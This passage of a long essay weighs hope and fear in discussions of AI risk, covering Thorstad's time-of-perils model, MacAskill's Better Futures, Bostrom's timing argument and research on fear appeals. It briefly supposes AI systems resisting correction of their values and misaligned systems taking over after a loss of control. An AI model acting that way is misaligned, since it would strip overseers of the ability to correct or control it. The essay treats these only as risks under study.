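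Tool AI deals with loss of control more directly, because a system that cannot take actions has few opportunities to escape. But a firm whose agents finish a day's work unaided will often outcompete one whose tools wait for instructions, and since 2025 the leading companies have built increasingly capable agents. Anthony Aguirre, a contributor to the scenario, still argues for purpose-built tools in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). He would back them with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation, which implies that the market won't choose tools by itself.

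The d/acc scenario has nearly the opposite problem. Spreading power widely makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, but also harder for anyone to halt a dangerous system. And a method for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) discusses the trade-offs of decentralisation and ways of combining the two pathways. One obvious combination would restrict the most general and autonomous systems while spreading narrow defensive tools as widely as possible.

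The scenarios are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions that forecasters can answer until 2030. If the milestones repeatedly fail to occur, people who hope for these futures will have to change how they expect to reach them or lower their estimate of success.

### Wishful thinking and salesmanship

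Arthur Schopenhauer called hope a "folly of the heart" and complained that it makes what we wish for seem probable. Political realists make a similar charge against hope in public life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moellendorf adds that hope crowds out other attitudes that might be more useful. For example, an AI company that spends its annual meeting discussing how AI could end cancer has less time to consider how its own agents might break into a hospital's computer systems.

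Some people who tell hopeful stories may also profit from them. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and Andreessen's firm invests in technology. EDRM accepts that money, fame and power are among the industry's motives, but rejects the cynical view that Amodei's essay is just a sales pitch to raise more money. A financial motive wouldn't make the essay false, but it might affect which futures we hear about, since a company that sells general-purpose agents has little reason to describe a wonderful world without them. Frightening stories can also serve companies, by making their products sound powerful. It is fairer to judge either kind of story by whether the teller names conditions under which their own company should stop.

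In *On optimism and pessimism*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) still holds a view he first set out in 2017, that optimism and pessimism are both biased distortions of the evidence. He now also asks which does more harm. Too much optimism could lead people to release unsafe systems, and too much pessimism could lead them to give up.

His answer depends on what the pessimism is about. When Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that he had almost no hope left, he used to wonder whether Yudkowsky should have sounded less certain, to avoid demoralising other researchers. A chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic changed his mind. It shows how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the famously hard P versus NP problem in computer science in between. Nobody knows where alignment falls on that scale, and experts who hide their gloomiest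 opinions make it harder to find out.

Häggström is more worried about pessimism over whether people can agree not to build a dangerous system, because such agreements depend on trust. His example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who in 2024 urged the United States to race towards artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner was optimistic that researchers would solve alignment but thought China would never hold back voluntarily. Häggström considers this combination extremely dangerous because it makes racing look safe and unavoidable.

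### Separating belief from effort

Häggström does accept one kind of optimism as rational: to have a well-calibrated view of the future, and to act on the assumption that the chances of a good one may depend on what we do. This is very close to constructive hope, and it suggests a reply to the charge of wishful thinking. What people believe should follow the evidence, while what they work towards can be the best outcome they think they can influence. Ignoring side effects, an effort is worthwhile if

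increase in the chance of success × value of success > cost of the effort

The original chance of success doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it from 5% to 6% is worth as much as raising it from 60% to 61%. A researcher who thinks a 5% chance makes the work pointless is therefore mistaken, unless the work would add almost nothing to that chance. For example, if alignment is close to impossible, one more researcher may make no measurable difference.

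The reply fails when the belief itself is supposed to help bring about success. If confidence makes success more likely, as Danaher's third claim holds, people have a practical reason to be more confident than the evidence warrants. Danaher can partly avoid this problem by asking them to believe only that they *can* succeed, not that they will. But even that belief may be false, and a group that needs to hold it will be slow to notice that it is false.

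Working toward a goal also tends to change what people believe about it. Engineers who have spent five years on a system, and who own shares in the company, will find it hard to conclude that nobody should release it. Telling them to separate their hopes from their estimates is unlikely to help much. It is more useful to have people who gain nothing from the release make the estimates, as METR tried to do at the four companies it examined.

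The formula fails most seriously when the effort itself can cause the disaster. It leaves out side effects, which is reasonable for a researcher testing safety methods but not for a company building the system. In the earlier example, building the system at once was a bad gamble because of the 10% chance of disaster. A company could honestly acknowledge those odds, sincerely want the benefit, and build the system anyway because that is the future it is working towards. The gamble would be just as bad even though nobody there was engaging in wishful thinking.

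## Does the long-run future gain more from preventing disaster or from aiming at something good?

Nick Bostrom argues for prevention. He says people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows this rule, called maxipok, ranks actions by how much they lower the chance of catastrophe and ignores how good the future would be without one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the rule can lead people to choose the worse of two futures.

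### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the number of people who could one day live. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at once. If each person lives for about a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

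Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters more than speed, although the argument may seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, the same expected loss as a rise of one percentage point in the chance of never settling it. On these figures, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

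The argument depends on an ethical view close to total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and so counts it as a loss if happy people never exist. It also assumes that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will probably last a very long time.

### How pessimism can weaken the case for prevention

Thorstad questions the assumption about survival in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, each century is worth the same amount, *v*, if humanity survives it. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is

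*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures the century itself and the future that follows, which together are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, or *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

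(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *fv*

If the risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. At 20% per century, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.5*v*. At 0.2%, halving it adds a tenth of a point to the chance of reaching a future worth 500*v*, which is also a gain of 0.5*v*. Removing this century's risk completely gains at most *v*.

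The comparison is worse for the pessimist if we consider equal reductions in percentage points. Removing one point of risk gains 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. A pessimist can fairly reply that one point should be easier to remove from a 20% risk than from a 2% risk.

Lasting reforms help less than one might expect. Halving a 20% risk in this century and every later one would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*, a good but not astronomical gain.

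Reducing the risk of disaster this century gains far more if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage that power. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth *v* for the century itself plus an expected 999*v* for later ones, so halving this century's risk gains 10% of 1,000*v*, or 100*v*. That is 200 times the gain when the risk in every later century stays at 20%.

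The next table applies Thorstad's formula to other cases. In each, the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts, and someone halves it in the first century only.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10*v* | 4.4*v* | 0.6*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.1% | 100*v* | 41*v* | 1.9*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.01% | 1,000*v* | 410*v* | 15*v* | 0.5*v* |

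Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

In this model, preventing a catastrophe has astronomical value only if later centuries will be much safer. Thorstad's university announced the result in *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). The headline is right if "optimism" means a low estimate of future risk, but the model doesn't show that cheerful people are better at preventing disasters.

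### Will later centuries be safer?

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the danger to pass, and finds none strong enough. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. If the people of such a country went from caring about each other to caring about everyone, the number of people they cared about would grow at most twentyfold, much less than the pessimist needs.

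Another reason is wealth, since Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the danger comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a machine that can deflect asteroids could also be used to aim one at the earth.

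Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of the earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that matters most to the debate over loss of control, which is that AI itself will end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. The risk of losing control might also be mostly one-off. If people get through the arrival of superintelligence safely, they may not face the same danger again every century. Work on alignment would then be closer to the 100*v* case than to the 0.5*v* one.

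This is a good reply, but it depends on a hopeful claim about what an aligned superintelligence would do and how long it would stay aligned. If each new generation of AI brings a new chance of losing control, the simple model is closer to the truth.

The pessimist has another reply that does not require confidence about the future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% for ever and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after this century. Halving this century's risk is then worth

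0.9 × 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 100*v* = 10.45*v*

Nearly all of the expected value of working on survival comes from the possibility that the time of perils ends. Someone who thinks it probably never will can therefore still have a strong reason to work on survival, as long as they give its ending a reasonable chance. This reply weakens as that chance shrinks, because the argument starts to resemble a bet on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

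Future centuries may also be worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, halving a constant 20% risk gains 2.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that number, the gain is 22.5*v*, and with the cube it is about 300*v*. Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, but Thorstad advises against relying on it, since demographers expect the human population to shrink in the long run. The faster value grows, the more pessimism about risk weakens the case for prevention. With quadratic growth, halving a risk of 0.2% would gain about 250,000*v*, compared with 22.5*v* for a risk of 20%.

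Even 0.5*v* is large, since *v* is the value of a whole century of human life. Lowering the chance of extinction by ten percentage points would save, on average, 800 million of the people alive today. Thorstad accepts that such benefits could justify some preventive work even without counting the distant future. The model mainly weakens the case that prevention is far more valuable than any alternative.

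### Better Futures: survival multiplied by flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the competition should include efforts to improve the future that we get if we survive. MacAskill makes this case in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays that Fin Moorhouse helped to write. The formal model, which MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) sets out, has two variables:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

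*S*, or Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if no such loss occurs, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If people made survival certain and changed nothing else, it would be worth 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If they left the risk alone but made sure that any surviving civilisation reached its full potential, it would be worth 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

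The result depends heavily on the starting figures. The first two rows below are MacAskill's examples, and the others show how the result changes when survival is less likely or flourishing is more likely.

| Chance of survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
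| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

There is always more to gain by improving whichever is lower: our chance of survival, or the share of the future's potential we would achieve if we survived. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, should therefore put survival first. Somebody who thinks we will probably survive but waste most of our opportunities should put improving the future first.

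These gains measure the room for improvement, not how much of it anyone could achieve. In MacAskill's example, one extra percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one extra point of flourishing adds 0.008. Work on survival is therefore better if the same effort would raise survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise flourishing. MacAskill considers this possibility the strongest argument against the Better Futures approach and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

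### Is a merely wonderful future good enough?

A figure of 10% for flourishing is compatible with a future much better than the present. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, at peace and free to live as they like, on an Earth where nature has recovered. MacAskill thinks the best feasible futures could be so much better that this utopia would achieve only a small part of their value.

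Many people will disagree, since few would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has an upper limit, and a happy society of that size comes close to it, then *F* could be 90%. Maxipok would then be a good rule, because nearly every future would be either excellent or worthless, so the main task would be to avoid the worthless ones.

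*Beyond Existential Risk* raises two objections to such a limit. First, the importance of what we do now would depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt or aliens are in distant galaxies, because their welfare would bring the total closer to the limit. Second, suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as much torture seems about ten times as bad. If a low limit applies only to good things, even a tiny chance of a hellish future could outweigh every possible good one. Human extinction would then look like an improvement, which isn't what defenders of maxipok want.

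They could also argue that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. Very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so they might spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. But a dictator might never want to do good, and a devout society might keep spending its surplus on temples. If different groups settle different parts of space, some regions may be close to ideal and others nearly worthless. The value of the future as a whole could then fall anywhere between the two.

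If intermediate outcomes are possible, maxipok can give bad advice. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If a free future is worth 100, then

without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

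By maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the expected value would be 90 without the government and 95 with it, so the government would be worth having. People who think the risk is high can therefore reasonably accept restrictions that would be indefensible if it were low.

A commenter in the online discussion *Against Maxipok* replies that a heuristic can be valuable even if it isn't strictly true. This defence is reasonable, since Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb. But the rule is least reliable when safety and freedom conflict, and plans to control AI could easily create such conflicts.

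### Can people improve the future permanently?

Attempts to improve the far future may have no lasting effect. Few people in the year 1000 could have predicted how a new law would affect life today. An extinction, by contrast, would still matter in a million years.

MacAskill replies that some decisions may soon become very hard to reverse. *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and institutions far into the future. Human rulers die and their successors may want different things, but an AI system can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals still match the original ones. A government could use such a system to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

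Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists other possible causes of permanent change, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is one person's judgement about unprecedented events, and he is not confident that they will happen.

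Rules for space are one example of how people could improve the long-run future. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources might gain a billion times as much energy as the earth receives from the sun. It could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance without fighting anyone. Governments could agree to ban such claims temporarily, or write treaties that expire unless the parties renew them. Both measures would leave more decisions about space to later generations, so nobody would need to know today what the best future looks like.

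MacAskill warns against committing to a particular utopia and recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes. In a viatopia, the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully. Aiming for viatopia is less likely to lock in a mistake than aiming for a particular utopia, though it is also less inspiring.

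MacAskill also suggests giving advanced AI good values as well as making it willing to accept correction. The two aims can conflict, because a system that is sure of its values has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change them, and its developers may have got those values wrong. It seems safer to keep such systems correctable at least until people have good ways to check their values.

A complete loss of control would usually defeat both kinds of work. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, and even the best constitution would do little good if a misaligned system ignored it. The exception is a system with partly decent values, which might produce a fairly good future after taking over. A partial loss of control could instead reduce flourishing. If institutions gradually stopped serving people but kept them alive and comfortable, the future might be poor but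 not worthless.

This gives people a reason to work on survival first. If we survive, we can try to improve the future later, but work to improve a future that never happens is wasted. Lock-in weakens this argument because there might be no later chance to improve the future. The point when people lose control over advanced AI might also be the point when a few winners settle everything else.

Doubts about lasting influence do not clearly favour work on preventing AI takeover either. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if only the survival of some civilisation descended from ours has lasting effects, a takeover might not count as a disaster, because the machines would carry on such a civilisation even if they killed everyone. Someone who wants to prevent takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that the values of those in charge can have very long-lasting effects,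 and so can hardly dismiss MacAskill's proposals on the grounds that only extinction does.

### The people who would die during a delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could save most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because people will also die if nobody builds it.

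In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, their risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it now raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster, *x*, satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends mainly on the figure of 1,400. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

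Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting removes some of the danger from AI, but about 2.5% of people die during that year. Waiting is worthwhile only while the reduction in danger outweighs those deaths. The table applies Bostrom's basic timing formula, which treats all years of life as equally valuable.

| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk is now 10% | Wait if it is now 50% |
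|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress means that the wait can be short.

In later versions of the model, Bostrom finds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about distant years, or if the 1,000th year of life is worth less to them than the 50th. They should wait less if superintelligence would also make life much better. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the wait too, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing for perhaps a few months or years before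 full deployment. He adds that badly designed pauses could do harm, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes, and he doesn't endorse any specific policy.

*Astronomical Waste* argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the basic 2026 model, when the remaining risk is small, the same reduction is worth a delay of about five months. The figures differ almost entirely because the 2003 paper counts people who might live later and the basic 2026 model does not. Bostrom has not necessarily changed his view, since the earlier paper already said that people who care mainly about those now alive should put more weight on speed.

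In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic predicts that people will remember its slogans and surgery metaphor and forget its assumptions. Bostrom replies that concern only for existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but could be one part of a more plausible view.

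Another objection comes from the paper's footnotes, where Bostrom says that the chance of disaster could also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then count as an improvement if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that a rise in average life expectancy does little to justify a launch by itself. Bostrom's later models partly address this problem by giving less weight to very long lives and more to the worst-off.

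The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on what else could save the people who are dying. If narrow AI tools could find treatments for ageing, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom acknowledges this and finds that such a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably.

Counting future people does not always favour a long delay in launching superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching it against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational. It would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept even more risk, so an AI company's leaders might gamble more than humanity as a whole should.

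### Which assumptions favour which side?

| Question | Favours prevention | Favours improving the future | Favours building AI sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe this century? | Likely, but people can prevent it | Unlikely, or very hard to change | Unlikely, or safety research is too slow to reduce the risk |
| What happens after this century if we survive? | Risk falls to a very low level | Risk falls, and early decisions last | Superintelligence removes other dangers |
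| How good is the future by default? | Close to the best possible | Far below the best possible | Much better than life now |
| Whose lives count? | Everyone's, including people not yet born | The same | Mostly those of people alive today |

Some of these assumptions have much better evidence than others. We know how many people die each day, and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely but at least draw on surveys and incidents. Nobody has comparable evidence that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of its potential rather than 1% or 90%. The huge ratios in *Better Futures* are therefore a good reason to study the question, but they only weakly support moving people away from work on loss of control.

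Preventing a loss of control is valuable under more of these assumptions than the alternatives are. It protects people alive now and those who may live later, and efforts to improve the long-run future would mostly be wasted if control were lost. That doesn't justify every preventive measure. A five-year treaty that delays a dangerous system leaves later choices open, while a permanent world authority over AI might reduce the risk by the same amount but make the future worse for as long as the authority lasts.

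## Do warnings or hopeful messages lead people to act?

Jonas thought we have a duty to cultivate fear of distant harm, while Amodei and others who call for more hopeful stories think fear is not enough. Both views make assumptions about what leads people to act. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions for decades, mostly with messages about smoking, cancer and vaccines. The experiments on AI are newer and mainly measure opinions, not actions.

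### Controlling the danger or the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into following its advice. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why such messages sometimes fail. According to the model, people judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge efficacy, meaning whether an action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

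Suppose a leaflet tells a family that radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, may be seeping into their cellar. If the leaflet also tells them where to buy a cheap test and how a fan can remove the gas, they will probably order the test. If it mentions only the cancer, the easiest way for them to reduce their fear may be to throw the leaflet away or decide that scientists exaggerate. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the first response as controlling the danger and the second as controlling the fear. A family that thinks its own risk is negligible has no reason to do either.

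ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Later researchers added collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together, as Ferrara, Roberto and Witte explain in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*. Collective efficacy matters for AI because hardly anyone acting alone can reduce the risk of losing control.

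### Do fear appeals work?

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal and of a comparison group. On average, people who saw a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.29). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

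Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. Appeals without one didn't backfire on average, although a strong version of the theory predicts that they should. The review also found no other type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired. Some individual samples did show a backfire, including 52 smokers in a 1966 experiment (an effect of −1.57), but a sample that small can easily mislead. These studies give little support to the claim that frightening people usually paralyses them.

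However, leaving the solution out of a message is different from describing a danger that has no known solution. Smokers know that people can quit, even if an anti-smoking poster doesn't mention it. The meta-analysis is therefore much weaker evidence of how people respond to a threat they believe they cannot influence, and many people may see AI that way.

Fear appeals worked better for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising, so they might be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for five years. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from fear and how much from the information in the messages.

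Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this research. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Evidence on behaviour is also thin in some fields. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

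### Describing gains or losses

Research on gain and loss framing addresses a narrower question than whether hope or fear works better. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of doing something, and a loss-framed message describes the harms of not doing it. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* gives two American examples. The American Cancer Society told smokers how their circulation and lungs would improve if they quit. The Centers for Disease Control, a government agency, showed former smokers who had lost their jawbones or their ability to speak. Both campaigns assumed the same danger and recommended the same action.

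*Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2011) combined 189 results from 94 published studies. Messages about the benefits of acting were slightly better at getting people to take preventive action than messages about the harms of not acting. The correlation was about 0.08, so framing accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in behaviour. Framing made no difference to attitudes or intentions, or to how well messages encouraged people to detect an illness, for instance by going for a screening.

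Framing seems to change what people do without changing what they intend to do, which is odd and a reason to be cautious about such a small effect. A later meta-analysis, *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, combined eight exercise studies with 1,110 participants and found no clear difference in behaviour. This evidence falls well short of showing that positive messages work much better than negative ones.

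### Sharing a warning or planting a tree

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because one person's actions make very little difference to the outcome. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on it. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

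The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they offered a tedious task in which participants searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

"Doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw them planted fewer trees than the control group, so willingness to share was a poor guide to whether people would act. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it.

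The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees partly because they had less time or patience left. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some interventions still reduced planting, while five others now increased it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharing a message differs from working on the problem, but weaker evidence that messages of doom make people give up.

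More hopeful approaches did not do much better. Asking people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change, raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, but it also reduced tree planting. An intervention about effective collective action increased belief in climate change even among sceptics, and increased policy support among people who already believed in it at least moderately. But in the main analysis, no intervention of any kind led people to plant more trees than the control group.

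*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared strategies in a similar way and found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote the practice. Experts are poor at predicting such results. In a study linked to the 63-country experiment, neither academics nor the public predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

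Hopeful messages can also differ from one another as much as they differ from warnings. A message of constructive hope, such as "Countries worked together to protect the ozone layer, and they can do it again", gives people a reason to think action might succeed, which raises efficacy in Witte's terms. A message of complacent hope, such as "Engineers always find an answer in the end", encourages people to leave the problem to engineers. It lowers the perceived threat, so it may reduce the motivation to act at all. None of the 11 interventions included a message that climate change would take care of itself, so the experiment cannot show how much harm complacent hope does.

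### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection that talk of extinction distracts from bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, some read about its immediate risks, and others read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

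Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. People still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. There was no consistent sign that the headlines made them less worried about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third study.

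These experiments are good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that concern about extinction leaves less for everything else. But five headlines can't show what happens after years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also points out that the results don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all of them to both bias and loss of control, even if voters care about both. The evidence from US politics that Swoboda and colleagues collected is more relevant to how institutions respond, though it covers only a short period.

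### What do warnings about AI change?

Longer warnings can shift opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

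The fall in confidence in safety testing could be a problem for people who write such warnings. More testing is one of the main things they want from companies, and readers who think it doesn't work may see less point in demanding it. In Witte's model, the packet seems to have both raised perceived threat and lowered perceived response efficacy. However, Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and some questions differed before and after, so part of the change could have another cause.

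In their main experiment, with 718 other participants, Hou and colleagues tested whether readers' opinions change when an article describes an AI system in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks". The wording made little or no difference. The article's claims seem to have mattered more than its style.

An even larger shift followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 89 attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered them. No self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

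A 20-point rise shows how easily one evening can change a newcomer's answer, and different speakers could have moved it the other way. The attendees had chosen to come, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event. Since 93% of attendees already thought reducing the risk should be a global priority, the event could win few new supporters.

### Jobs, children and extinction

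In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested how compelling 1,063 Americans found 18 warnings about AI in October 2025. The warnings covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four warnings at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Warnings about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while existential risk ranked last.

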